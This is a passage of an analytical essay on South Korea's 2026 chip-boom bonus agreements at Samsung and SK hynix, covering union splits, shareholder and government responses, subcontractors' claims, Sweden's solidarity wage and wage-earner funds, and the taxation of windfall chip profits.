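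Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics management and union reach tentative wage deal, halt general strike* collects estimates of what the strike would have cost Samsung. The union's estimate was the lowest, at 30 trillion won, even though it had every reason to make the threat look large. JP Morgan thought the strike could cut the year's operating profit by more than 40 trillion won. Others feared losses above 100 trillion won if the stoppage ruined equipment and half-finished wafers. By contrast, if 78,000 workers earning 80 million won a year had all struck for 18 days, they would have lost about 0.3 trillion won in wages, a hundredth of the union's estimate of Samsung's loss. This imbalance is even greater than the one in the hypothetical plant at the height of the boom.

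The government could weaken the strike threat through emergency arbitration, which allows the labour minister to suspend a strike for 30 days. On 17 May the prime minister said the government might use this power. President Lee Jae Myung, a former labour lawyer, asked whether there was not an "appropriate line" in the use of collective action. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, then mediated in person. The two sides signed at 10:30 p.m. on 20 May, an hour and a half before the first planned day of the strike.

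A week later, nearly 74 percent of more than 62,000 union members backed the deal, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026). The deal covers about 78,000 employees, a little over 60 percent of the workforce.

### Samsung's profit base and thresholds

Samsung kept its existing yearly bonus and added a second one for the chip division. The pool for the new bonus is 10.5 percent of what the first reports called "business performance", a measure that management and the union were to select together. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's $20 billion bonus deal fuels wage demands beyond AI sector* defines the base more precisely as the chip division's profit for the previous year, excluding one-off gains such as those from currency movements. 박 and 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 반도체 특별성과급, 내년 주총 후 지급…3월 말~4월 초*, report that the detailed rules Samsung sent to staff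 on 7 October set the first pool at 10.5 percent of the division's operating profit for 2026. Profits and losses from phones, televisions and appliances do not count.

Unlike SK hynix's scheme, Samsung's ten-year scheme requires the chip division to make an operating profit of at least 200 trillion won in each year from 2026 to 2028, and at least 100 trillion in each year from 2029 to 2035. The division passed the 2026 threshold by the end of September, with 142.9 trillion won in the first half and 106.5 trillion in the third quarter. A year earlier, its profit was running at 28 trillion won a year, far below either threshold.

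In an ordinary year, the 200 trillion won threshold protects Samsung's money for the next plant. If its chip division earned 60 trillion won, it would owe staff no special bonus, whereas SK hynix would owe 6 trillion on the same profit. Once the division reaches the threshold, however, the 10.5 percent rate applies to all its profit, so a profit of 250 trillion won produces a bonus pool of about 26 trillion. If Samsung paid 10.5 percent only on the profit above 200 trillion, similar to the French formula's deduction for equity, the pool would be about 5 trillion.

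A threshold like this also gives managers an incentive to delay profit. If profit is 200 trillion won, the pool is 21 trillion, but if profit is 199 trillion, there is no pool. In a year that ends near the threshold, moving a small amount of profit into the next year could save shareholders 20 trillion won, so the union would have a strong reason to examine the accounts.

### How Samsung divides the pool

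Forty percent of the pool goes to the whole chip division, and the other 60 percent goes to its business units according to their results. The units are memory, contract manufacturing (called foundry) and chip design. Only memory is likely to make a profit in 2026 and so receive the performance-based part. Departments without their own revenue, such as research, finance and human resources, receive 70 percent of the memory unit's rate.

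If profit is 300 trillion won, the pool is 31.5 trillion won. The common 40 percent is 12.6 trillion won, or about 160 million won for each of the 78,000 employees. A memory worker gets around 440 million won more from the rest of the pool. By October, forecasters expected Samsung as a whole to earn about 370 trillion won. On that basis, 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야* gives higher estimates for a memory worker earning a little over 80 million won a year.

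| Bonus before tax, million won | May estimate (300 trillion won of profit) | October estimate (about 370 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | up to 600 | 750 |
| Research, finance and other shared departments | 420 | 530 |
| Foundry and chip design | 160 | 240 |
| Phones, televisions and appliances | 6 | 6 |

The foundry and chip design units get their full share of the common pool for 2026 even though they lose money. Starting with the 2027 bonus, a loss-making unit will get only 60 percent of its share, so 160 million won would become 96 million.

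Samsung pays the new bonus entirely in its own shares, after tax. *7.5억 vs 2.4억···삼성전자 DS 성과급, 사업부 따라 3배* (강, 2026) reports that the company will withhold 49.5 percent for income tax, so a memory worker with a bonus of 750 million won would receive shares worth about 379 million won. Staff can sell a third of their shares immediately, a third after one year and the rest after two. Samsung will convert the bonus at the share price on the day of payment, so a fall before then does not reduce its value, but the price could fall before staff can sell the other two-thirds.

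The South Korean government initially collects more tax from a won paid as a bonus to a highly paid chip worker than from a won that Samsung keeps as profit. The bonus reduces Samsung's corporate tax, but the top corporate rate is only a little over half the 49.5 percent that Samsung will withhold from its staff in income tax. The government may tax the profit again, however, when Samsung pays it out as a dividend.

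Paying staff in shares saves Samsung little cash, because it has to buy the shares first. In June, it was planning to buy back about 90 trillion won of shares, according to AsiaOne's *Samsung Electronics plans $76.5b share buyback* (2026), and its share price rose more than 6 percent on the news. Shareholders benefit because the purchases support the share price and staff who own shares have a reason to care about it. But shares given to staff stay in circulation, so other shareholders gain less than if Samsung cancelled them.

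| | SK hynix | Samsung chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operating profit | 10 percent | 10.5 percent |
| Profit base | Whole company | Chip division, without one-off gains |
| Minimum profit | None in the reported terms | 200 trillion won a year to 2028, then 100 trillion |
| Years | 2025 to 2034 | 2026 to 2035 |
| Cap per person | None | None |
| Form of payment | Half cash, half shares | All shares, after tax |
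| Expected bonus for 2026 | About 700 million won | 240 to 750 million won, depending on the unit |
| Members' vote | 57 percent in favour | Nearly 74 percent in favour |

### The split inside Samsung

The May agreement gave each employee in Samsung's device division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, shares worth 6 million won. A memory worker could expect a hundred times as much. The device workers' anger soon changed the balance among Samsung's unions. The Samsung Electronics Labor Union lost its majority status within two weeks of settling. On 4 June it had 58,270 members and needed 64,440 to represent half of Samsung's workforce, according to 김 (2026), in *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*. Many device workers joined the Samsung Electronics Company Union, which by mid-July had 28,569 members, about 55 percent of the division, according to South China Morning Post's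 *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers* (2026). On 16 July about 7,000 people, by the police's count, filled the road outside the Suwon plant, according to 황 (2026), in *[르포] "37년 헌신이 부정당했다"⋯삼성전자 수원사업장 뒤덮은 7000명의 검은 물결*. The organisers played a video of the late chairman Lee Kun-hee promising to share the fruits of success with staff and suppliers.

Besides citing the size of the gap, the device workers argue that their division's profits helped pay for the now highly profitable chip plants in earlier years, and that the high memory prices that enrich the chip division raise their own division's costs. The device division made 2.1 trillion won in the first half of 2026, down from 8 trillion a year earlier, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026). Roh Tae-moon, who runs the division, told staff that pay should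 follow business results.

Giving the device division its own 10.5 percent pool would add little to its employees' bonuses. On an annual profit of 4.2 trillion won, twice the division's first-half figure, the pool would be 0.44 trillion won, or about 8.5 million won for each of its 51,700 employees, compared with the 6 million they received. They can gain much more only from a pool that covers the whole company. If Samsung spread the 31.5 trillion won from the May estimate equally over all 128,881 employees, each would get about 244 million won. A memory worker would then lose more than half of the expected bonus, so the chip-side union has little reason to agree.

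The device workers' own demand comes close to the same figure. They want 1,000 Samsung shares each, or about 230 million won a person, at an estimated total cost of more than 12 trillion won. That total is nearly six times what their division earned in half a year, so the chip division would have to pay for it. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University, thinks Samsung should merge the two pay systems in the long run, partly because the company can assign people to either division whatever their training. He also expects the chip business to enter a downturn in perhaps five years, which could reverse the gap. The device division would then support the chip division, as it has in past slumps.

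The device workers' legal challenge has failed so far. The Samsung Electronics Company Union asked the Suwon District Court to suspend the agreement, and the court refused on 23 June (권, 2026, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*). It dismissed the request about the tentative deal because the parties had already signed the final one on 27 May. The union had also left the joint bargaining group before the ratification vote, so the court did not accept that it still had a participant's rights. In August the union filed a complaint with the regional labour commission, alleging that the chip-side union had broken its duty to represent all workers fairly. If the commission finds discrimination, it could order a remedy or reopen the talks, according to 강 (2026, *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*).

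A stronger case may come from the National Samsung Electronics Union, which stayed in the joint bargaining group and took part in the vote. In early December more than 96 percent of its voting members refused to ratify the bonus clause, on a turnout of 55 percent. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*, reports that the union plans to ask a court to block the payment. The union questions whether the mandate it gave the chip-side union covered a new bonus for only one division. The chip-side union replies that the National union's own negotiators took part in the talks and that it later asked Samsung to carry out the agreement. All of the National union's delegates from the chip division resigned over the decision.

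Samsung's workers keep splitting into more unions. Organisers filed papers for a sixth union on 4 November and a seventh on 13 November (류, 2026, *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*). The leader of the seventh used to head the chip-side union's branch in Gwangju. The chip-side union intends to negotiate alone in the 2027 wage talks, which began on 1 December, even though the device workers rallied again in November to be included.

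### Shareholders and the government

Shareholders opposed both deals. A group at Samsung said the settlement was void without a shareholder vote, and individual investors sued SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, on similar grounds. In July, activists including the Korea Shareholders Movement Headquarters filed complaints against the heads of both companies with the police, and against the labour minister with the agency that investigates senior officials. They argue that companies are not allowed to bargain with unions over bonuses tied to profit (Nam, 2026, *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*).

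The economic objection is that the agreements pay workers too early. Kim Sang-bong, an economist at Hansung University, would subtract corporate tax, necessary investment and a return for shareholders from operating profit, and share only what remains. He thinks the Korean agreements put the union first. President Lee has also criticised a union's claim to a fixed share of profit before tax. The stronger part of the objection is that neither company deducts a return on the money that built its plants, since ordinary wages are also paid before tax. Hwang Yong-sik, a professor at Sejong University, is correct that companies used to set aside money for investment before they decided on bonuses, and that the new formula reverses the order. His complaint that a slice of earnings has become a "fixed cost" is not quite right, because the slice shrinks with profit.

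The government has largely sided with the shareholders. In July, the president said that disputes over a fixed share of operating profit should not count as labour disputes. If that became law, unions could presumably no longer strike lawfully over such a share, and would lose the strike threat that won the Samsung deal. In August, the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said officials were discussing changes to company and financial-market law that would require shareholders to approve bonuses tied to profit. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called the president's remarks irresponsible and again defended bargaining over profits.

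Shareholders already have a partial veto, because since March 2026 South Korean company law has required firms to get a plan approved at a shareholders' meeting before paying staff in treasury shares. Samsung's bonus therefore depends on a vote in March 2027, a few weeks after the company sets the payout rates and just before payment is due. 박 sees no particular sign that shareholders will reject the plan, but Samsung's published rules contain no alternative if they do.

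At SK hynix the same vote gives investors almost no power. Kwak has told staff that if shareholders reject the share plan, the company will pay the whole bonus in cash, which many workers originally wanted. The law covers only the form of the payment, not its size. Shareholders could reject the 10 percent itself only under the wider change that the government is discussing.

### Demands at other firms

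Unions at other companies began asking for similar terms within days of the Samsung settlement. By July, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korean unions push for higher payouts after Samsung's US$400,000 bonus* (2026), Hyundai Motor's assembly workers had held a three-day partial strike to demand up to 30 percent of consolidated profit. Unions at the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the telecoms firm LG Uplus wanted at least 30 percent of operating profit. Thousands of workers at Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging service, went on strike for the first time, demanding up to 15 percent. Workers at Hanwha Aerospace and HD Hyundai Electric wanted an end to bonus caps.

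These percentages are higher than the chipmakers', probably because there is less profit per worker to share. They are harder to justify as a share of rent. Shipbuilding is only now recovering from a long downturn, so much of a good year's profit there is probably quasi-rent, a delayed return on earlier investment. A strike would also hurt most of these employers less than it would have hurt Samsung, which was selling everything it could make.

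The Korea Enterprises Federation called the Samsung terms unique to Samsung. Hwang expects them to become the norm because other Korean firms tend to copy Samsung. The federation has the stronger economic argument, since a union needs both a large profit and the ability to threaten a costly strike to get such terms. But norms can spread without either, and a worker who sees a neighbour receive 700 million won may be less willing to accept an ordinary raise.

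### TSMC leaves the decision to its board

TSMC shares a similar fraction of its profit without any such agreement. Its articles of association entitle employees to at least 1 percent of annual profit, and the board decides how much more to pay. In February 2026 the board approved NT$206.1 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, up from NT$140.6 billion for 2024. Each sum was about 12 percent of that year's net profit and a little over 10 percent of operating profit. Employees receive half in quarterly payments during the year and the other half the following July.

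TSMC's workers therefore get almost exactly the share that SK hynix's unions won, but far less money each. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, so the average payout for 2025 was at most about NT$2.6 million, or roughly $80,000. If the board keeps to 12 percent, the third quarter of 2026 will add about NT$92 billion to that year's total.

TSMC's board could pay a smaller bonus in any year, and staff have no contract to prevent it. Their protection is the company's need to keep engineers whom rivals want to hire, as in the American patent study. Shareholders face neither a ten-year commitment nor the risk of a strike over the formula, and the board can set aside cash for a new plant before it decides on the bonus.

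## Workers outside the winning firms

A profit-sharing agreement covers only the firm's direct employees. The SK hynix and Samsung agreements give nothing to the contractors' crews who move materials around the plant, the staff of parts makers, or the people who package and test chips in other countries, though all of them help make memory chips.

### Why bargaining stops at the firm's boundary

In the bargaining formula, workers get their outside wage plus a fraction of the surplus at their own employer. Suppose a contractor supplies the invented memory plant with 200 people who move wafers and chemicals. It pays each of them 50 million won a year and keeps a margin of 4 million won per worker. If they strike, the most they can win from the contractor is that 4 million each. But a strike that stops the plant during the boom costs its owner 17.8 billion won a day, or 89 million per striker.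 The owner has the money, but the crew is employed by the contractor. The owner can also replace the contractor, so striking is risky for the crew.

Makers of parts and materials usually have little bargaining power because a chipmaker buys from more than one of them. It can carry on when one stops, and it has little reason to pay above the going price. Some suppliers, however, earn a windfall of their own. Hanmi Semiconductor, a Korean company whose machines bond the layers of HBM, kept more than 40 percent of its revenue as operating profit in 2024 because few others could build such machines.

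Packaging and assembly workers abroad have the weakest legal claim to the profits, because Korean labour law does not cover their plants. Samsung packages chips in Suzhou, China, and SK hynix in Chongqing, China, while independent assembly firms employ many more people in Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines. Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon told the International Labour Organization's conference in June 2026 that the benefits of AI should not stay in "a few countries and companies", Jung reports, but his proposals dealt with suppliers in Korea.

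### The gap in pay

Statistics Korea put average monthly pay before tax in 2023 at 5.93 million won in large firms and 2.98 million in small and medium-sized ones. Some of that gap comes from longer hours and more experienced staff at the large firms. In the labour ministry's June 2022 survey, which compares hourly pay, regular staff at workplaces with fewer than 300 people earned about 58 percent as much as regular staff at larger ones, and temporary and other non-regular staff at the smaller workplaces earned about 44 percent as much. Neither source separates suppliers from other small firms.

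These figures predate the boom. SK hynix expects to pay each employee a bonus of roughly 700 million won for 2026, which equals almost twenty years of average pay at a small or medium-sized firm.

Few workers at small firms have a union that could close the gap. The labour ministry found that in 2023, 37 percent of workers at workplaces with 300 or more people were union members, compared with 1 percent at workplaces with 30 to 99.

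SK hynix's profit-sharing bonus gives union members a small stake in low supplier prices, which makes them less likely to take the suppliers' side. Some critics go further and say the bonuses make suppliers poorer. Asia Business Daily carries the argument that a fixed share of profit for the main firm's staff will force subcontractors to cut costs, but the staff's stake is too small to support that claim. SK hynix deducts what it pays suppliers before it calculates operating profit. If it paid them 1 trillion won more, the bonus pool would shrink by 100 billion won, or about 2.9 million won for each of 35,000 employees. The other 900 billion won would come from shareholders and the state, and shareholders wanted low supplier prices long before the bonus existed.

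### The social solidarity wage

On 27 May 2026, a week after mediating the Samsung settlement, Kim Young-hoon called for a public debate on how to share big firms' excess profits. He spoke of a Korean "social solidarity wage" that would pass some of those gains to workers at other firms, especially suppliers. In an interview for Reuters' *South Korea labour minister calls on tech firms* (2026), he said companies that beat their profit targets should consider sharing the excess, after tax, with suppliers, subcontractors and their workers. He argued that Samsung's success also depended on 1,700 suppliers and on the communities that provide its water and electricity. He mentioned paying suppliers higher contract prices and investing in their staff as possible methods.

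The first method would be cheap in a boom for the invented plant, which spends 0.6 trillion won a year on power and materials. Paying 10 percent more would cost 60 billion won, a little over 1 percent of the 5 trillion won of rent it earns when memory sells at 75,000 won a module. But the higher price goes to the supplier's owner. If that owner passed on 29 percent, the share that workers captured in the American patent study, staff would get 17 billion won. Lee Jong-sun, who supports the idea, wants suppliers to have "enough room" to raise wages, but they may not use it without a union or a condition in the contract.

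The conservative opposition called the proposal dangerous state intervention. Kim answered that it was reinvestment in the supply chain, since better parts make better chips. By 21 June he was ruling out any forced division of profits, according to Kim Yong-hun's *Labor minister calls excess-profit plan 'social reinvestment,' not forced redistribution* (2026). He also declined to choose a method, because naming one would make social dialogue impossible.

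The ministry held a forum on 14 July, after postponing it from 1 June. Participants proposed a special-purpose tax on excess profits and a national wage commission, according to a Financial News editorial that opposed both, *In an era of hyper-competition, profits should be reinvested rather than distributed* (2026). Labour groups asked for redistribution and business groups for more investment. The forum did not settle the rate of the solidarity wage, who would pay it or who would receive it. In November the government assigned the wider problem to a task force on disparities under the finance minister, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to launch task force to tackle disparities* (2026).

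### Is profit a subject for bargaining?

The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions wants bargaining over profit to include subcontracted workers, which would reduce bonuses for the main firms' own staff. If SK hynix's pool of 25 trillion won had to cover another 35,000 people on contractors' payrolls, each employee's bonus would fall from about 714 million won to 357 million. Samsung's chip workers would not share their pool even with colleagues who make phones. In *What the Debate on Excess Profits Is Missing*, the columnist Lee (2026) thinks it unrealistic to rely on the goodwill of large-company unions, and the two settlements are consistent with his view.

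The labour ministry's guidelines of 3 September largely adopt the Korea Enterprises Federation's view that profit is not a subject for bargaining. Under them, employers no longer have to negotiate over demands for a share of sales, operating profit or net profit, and unions may not strike over them. The ministry reasons that profit also pays for research, new plants, dividends and tax, so promising a share to staff affects people outside the negotiations. Money Today's *Operating profit-linked performance bonuses are not subject to labor disputes* (2026) reports that firms may still agree to such bonuses voluntarily and that existing agreements stand. It also reports that Kim Young-hoon, when asked, said a strike like the one Samsung's union had threatened would now be illegal.

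Whether the rule applies depends on how a union words its demand. A bonus set as a fixed sum or a percentage of salary can still be a subject for bargaining. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions, the other national confederation, objects in Financial News' *Mandatory Bargaining Over 'n% Performance Bonuses' Not Allowed* (2026) that unions will return each year with a new figure. The ministry has also steered unions away from bonuses that shrink with profit and towards fixed sums, which are riskier for the firm.

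The guidelines also do not bind the courts (The Korea Herald, *New guidelines take effect immediately but do not bind courts*, 2026). The ministry chose guidelines because changing the enforcement decree would have taken at least three months.

Some scholars would leave bargaining as it is and give firms incentives to be generous. Ahn Jong-ki, of Korea University, proposes advantages in public procurement, regulation and tax for firms that raise subcontractors' pay. He wants arrangements that last, whereas the next government could drop a direct order to hand over money. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, says current law does not let a third party decide what one firm's workers should get.

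Incentives of this kind probably suit builders and carmakers better than chipmakers. Memory makers sell mainly to foreign cloud companies, so preference in Korean government contracts is worth little to them. A tax credit would have to be large to offset the cost of paying suppliers more. If a firm pays suppliers an extra 100 won, deducting that from profits taxed at 25 percent saves it 25 won and a 20 percent credit saves another 20, so it still loses 55. Faster permits for power, water and land may be the strongest incentive, because they are worth a great deal to a company that can sell everything it makes.

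### What the Yellow Envelope law changed

South Korea amended its trade union law in September 2025, and the changes took effect on 10 March 2026. People call the amendment the Yellow Envelope law after the envelopes in which supporters sent money to strikers at SsangYong Motor, whom a court had ordered to pay damages. It limits such damages claims and lets workers strike over a wider range of disputes. For subcontractors, the important change is that the definition of an employer now includes a company that has no contract with the workers but exercises real and specific control over their working conditions.

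In 2016 a union of subcontracted workers at the Hyundai Heavy Industries shipyard asked the shipbuilder five times to negotiate, and it refused each time. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by eight to four on 21 May 2026, according to Financial News' *No Duty to Bargain with HHI Subcontractor Union* (2026). The majority held that under the old law a company had to bargain only if it had an explicit or implied labour contract with the workers, and that the new definition does not apply to earlier cases.

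Subcontractors' unions used the new right at once. By 5 June, unions at 1,137 subcontracted workplaces had demanded talks with 431 main firms, according to labour ministry figures in Hwang (2026), *S. Korea: First 100 days of amended trade union law*. Of these firms, 81 had posted the notice that opens the procedure and 8 had begun negotiating. Unions do much better when they take a refusal to the labour relations commissions, the state bodies that decide who counts as an employer. By mid-June the commissions had sided with subcontractors in more than 80 percent of recent cases, Asia Business Daily reports. The Investor's *First major test of 'Yellow Envelope' law broadens employer responsibility* (2026) reports that one commission ruled Hyundai Motor an employer, for bargaining purposes, of about 1,675 people in logistics, security, cleaning, canteens and car sales.

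*"Like Samsung, Us Too"* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the union at a logistics contractor serving chipmaker SK hynix's Cheongju plant announced collective action in May. It demanded direct talks with SK hynix and an end to discrimination in bonuses. These workers are in the same position as the invented crew of 200, and the new law lets their union take its demand to SK hynix, which earns the profits.

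Winning recognition would not automatically give a subcontractors' union the right to bargain over the bonus. The union can bargain with the main firm only over conditions that firm controls, which the law firm Hwawoo expects to be matters such as safety and working hours. But in July 2025 the Seoul Administrative Court ruled that a shipbuilder controlled the bonuses and school-fee support of its contractors' staff and had to negotiate over both, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim. Shin & Kim now thinks higher courts will probably overturn that ruling and three like it, because they are based on the old law. The ruling's reasoning could still influence decisions under the new law, which adopts the same test of control.

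The September guidelines add a second obstacle by letting SK hynix refuse to discuss any demand from the Cheongju crew for a percentage of its profit. The crew has a better argument for a fixed bonus, provided it can show that SK hynix controls what the contractor pays. The law offers much less to workers at an outside parts factory, where the chipmaker sets the price and the specification but seldom the hours or the pay.

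### Equal pay across firms in Sweden

The phrase "solidarity wage" comes from Sweden. Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at LO, the confederation of blue-collar unions, set out the policy in a report to its 1951 congress. Their rule was equal pay for equal work, whatever the employer's profit. From the mid-1950s LO negotiated pay for most manual workers with a single employers' confederation and raised the lowest wages fastest. Firms that could not pay these wages had to modernise or close, and the state retrained their workers and helped them move to growing firms. Tight government budgets were supposed to keep inflation and profits down.

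The table applies this to the invented plant during the boom and to two invented suppliers. The second column shows the value of output per worker, minus the cost of materials and a normal return to investors.

| Million won per worker a year | Output after capital costs | Pay if each firm bargains alone | Left for owners | Pay under a common wage | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supplier | 60 | 50 | 10 | 80 | −20 |
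| Good supplier | 100 | 55 | 45 | 80 | 20 |
| Chip plant | 1,080 | 210 | 870 | 80 | 1,000 |

Workers at the good supplier gain 25 million won each, paid by their own employer, and the weak supplier closes. The chip plant's 5,000 workers lose 130 million won each, so its owner gains 0.65 trillion won a year. A solidarity wage narrows the pay gap, but it raises the richest firm's profit and transfers nothing from that firm to workers elsewhere.

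Pay gaps between Swedish workers shrank a great deal between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Douglas Hibbs and Håkan Locking, in *Wage Dispersion and Productive Efficiency* (2000), found that narrowing the gaps between industries raised productivity, as Rehn and Meidner had predicted, but narrowing gaps within workplaces lowered it.

The strain showed first in the profitable firms, where managers paid local supplements to keep good workers and some workers rebelled against wage restraint. Around 5,000 miners at the state iron-ore company LKAB struck without their union's approval in the winter of 1969–70. Lee's column attributes the end of the system to this kind of resistance and an economic downturn, but employers did at least as much to end it. In 1983 the engineering employers, who wanted freedom to pay skilled workers more, persuaded the metalworkers' union to sign a separate agreement,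 and central bargaining never fully recovered.

### The Meidner plan

LO's members could see that their wage restraint was enriching shareholders, and in the early 1970s the confederation asked Meidner for a remedy. In 1975 he, Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond proposed that every large company issue new shares each year worth 20 percent of its profit and give them to union-controlled wage-earner funds. The money would stay in the company. Individual workers would receive no shares or payouts, because Meidner did not want staff at profitable firms to gain more than staff elsewhere.

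Ownership would have shifted at a speed set by profit. If a company earns a return *r* on its capital, it issues new shares worth 0.2*r* of that capital, and if the old owners put in no more money, after *n* years they hold

1 ÷ (1 + 0.2*r*)^*n*

of the company. At a return of 10 percent, the funds have half after 35 years. The invented plant makes an operating profit of 5.5 trillion won in a boom year on capital of 10 trillion, a return of 55 percent, and at that rate the funds would have half in under seven years.

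The plan shared a windfall while leaving the cash in the firm for the next plant, but it didn't solve the hold-up problem, because it took its fifth from all profit, including quasi-rent. An investor who needs an 8 percent return would see it diluted to about 6.3 percent, so he would need a plant that earned a little over 10 percent.

LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976. In September the Social Democrats lost power after 44 years, following a campaign in which nuclear power and the funds were both central issues. Businesses fought the plan unusually hard, and in October 1983 some 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm. The party's leaders had never asked for the plan. During the final debate, a press photographer photographed a verse that the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, was writing, in which he called the funds crap that the party had now dragged all this way.

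The version that parliament passed in December 1983 kept little besides the name. A 20 percent tax on companies' inflation-adjusted profit above an allowance, together with a small payroll charge, financed five regional funds that bought shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company. Payments stopped in 1990. After the 1991 election, a new centre-right government abolished the funds and put much of the money into research foundations and venture capital.

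The funds had powerful opponents and hardly any defenders. Shareholders knew what they stood to lose. Metalworkers at profitable companies would have given up higher wages and received nothing they could spend or sell, and polls found little enthusiasm even among LO's members. The white-collar confederation, TCO, could not agree on a position. Many Swedes without shares also disliked the prospect of unions owning the companies they bargained with.

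The first difficulty for the chip industry is that a Swedish solidarity wage begins with pay restraint by the best-paid workers, and SK hynix and Samsung have promised their staff the opposite until 2034 and 2035. If their staff did accept less, shareholders would keep the difference unless the government also taxed the profit or took shares for a public fund. Korea also has no counterpart to LO that could exchange one group's restraint for another group's raise. *The Solidarity Income System Ignoring the Value of 'Fairness'*, an Asia Business Daily column, reports that in 2021 two government advisory bodies suggested trimming the pay of executives and regular staff at large firms to raise that of others. Business replied that the idea was incompatible with market logic.

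Workers who receive the Samsung and SK hynix bonuses know the sum they are owed and will vote, strike or sue to keep it. The wage-earner funds had no such defenders, and Kim Young-hoon's proposal has none yet, because nobody has defined what staff at Samsung's 1,700 suppliers would receive. The logistics crew at Cheongju is in a better position because it has a union, a named company to bargain with and a bonus next door to compare with its own pay.

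## Taxing the windfall

The state can spend tax money on suppliers' staff, phone workers and everyone else the bonus agreements leave out. South Korea already collects a large part of the chip profits through ordinary corporate tax. A special tax could collect more but, depending on its design, could also discourage companies from building new plants.

### What corporate tax already collects

In June 2026, the government forecast that Samsung and SK hynix would pay 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than they paid in 2025, Jung reports. The increase is probably closer to 110 trillion, because the most the two firms had ever paid in one year was 15.6 trillion, in 2019 (권 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*).

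Big companies pay 25 percent on taxable income above 300 billion won, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*, and Deloitte puts the local surtax at a further 2.5 percent. In September the finance ministry estimated that the two firms' operating profit would reach 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). A quarter of that is about 160 trillion won, well above the ministry's tax forecast of 125 trillion. The two figures should not match exactly, because the profit estimate is three months newer than the tax forecast and companies pay part of each year's tax in the following year. But tax credits also account for some of the gap.

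A tax credit reduces a firm's tax bill directly, whereas a deduction reduces only its taxable profit. According to PwC, a large chipmaker can claim a credit of 20 percent of its spending on chipmaking equipment until the end of 2029, plus 10 percent of any spending above its average for the previous three years. Research on chips earns a credit of at least 30 percent. The government expects the investment credit to cost 16.6 trillion won in 2027 and the research credit 10.5 trillion, according to *韓國27兆半導體稅務減免 引發成果分配與社會回報質疑* (吳, 2026). Those totals cover every industry. Even if Samsung and SK hynix claimed all 27 trillion, they would still owe about 132 trillion on the September estimate, so credits probably cut their tax by a sixth at most. A minimum tax of 17 percent of taxable income also limits how much large companies can claim in any one year.

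The credits matter much more to a plant that earns only an ordinary return. For the hypothetical 10 trillion won memory plant, a 20 percent credit is worth 2 trillion if all the spending qualifies, though land and most buildings do not. Deducting the plant's cost from taxable profit over ten years saves another 1.7 trillion in today's money. The state therefore bears about 37 percent of the cost and takes only 25 percent of the surplus. For an owner with enough other profit to use the credit at once, the plant is worth building if memory sells at about 22,600 won a module, compared with 25,000 won without the tax or credit. South Korea thus subsidises marginal chip plants and taxes very profitable ones, which leaves some room to tax the boom more heavily.

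The table shows how much national revenue now depends on these companies. It combines Xinhua's figures with those in Park (2026), in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*, and with a forecast of total 2027 revenue that Kim, Lee and Kim reported in September.

| Trillion won | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 103.6 | about 85 | 136.4 | 216.7 |
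| All national taxes | 395.9 | 373.9 | 478.6 | 584.4 |

If the June forecast holds, Samsung and SK hynix will pay well over half of all corporate tax in 2027 and about a fifth of all national tax. The boom also raises revenue from other taxes. The ministry expects income tax revenue to grow by 16.9 percent in 2026, partly because of chip and finance bonuses and a special dividend from Samsung. Securities transaction tax brought in 8.2 trillion won between January and July, more than four times the year before (Jun 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*), but this revenue has probably shrunk since the share market fell.

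The treasury receives much of its corporate tax the year after companies earn the profit. Companies with a December year-end settle the previous year's bill in March and make an interim payment in August. In the first half of 2026 Samsung paid 3.99 trillion won and SK hynix 7.22 trillion, according to The Korea Times' 2026 report *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1*, mostly on their 2025 profits. They earned a combined operating profit of 245 trillion won in the same six months. Much of the 2027 revenue will be tax on profits the companies have already made, and a fall in memory prices would reduce revenue mostly in 2028. The last slump cut corporate tax revenue from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024.

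The National Assembly has already based spending plans on this revenue. On 2 December it passed a record budget of 825 trillion won for 2027, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026). The government intends to save part of the excess revenue in the Future Fund.

### A tax on rent alone

Corporate tax takes a quarter of all profit, including the ordinary return that makes a project worth starting. In 1948 the American economist E. Cary Brown described a tax that spares this return. The state pays a fixed share of every cost in the year the firm pays it, and takes the same share of every receipt. At a rate of 40 percent, the state is like a partner who puts up 40 percent of the money and owns 40 percent of the project.

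Few governments want to pay 40 percent of the cost of a mine years before it produces anything. Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross, economists with experience of mining policy in Papua New Guinea, proposed an alternative in *Uncertainty, Risk Aversion and the Taxing of Natural Resource Projects* (1975). Under their resource rent tax, the state pays nothing at the start and collects nothing until the investor has recovered the full cost plus a normal return.

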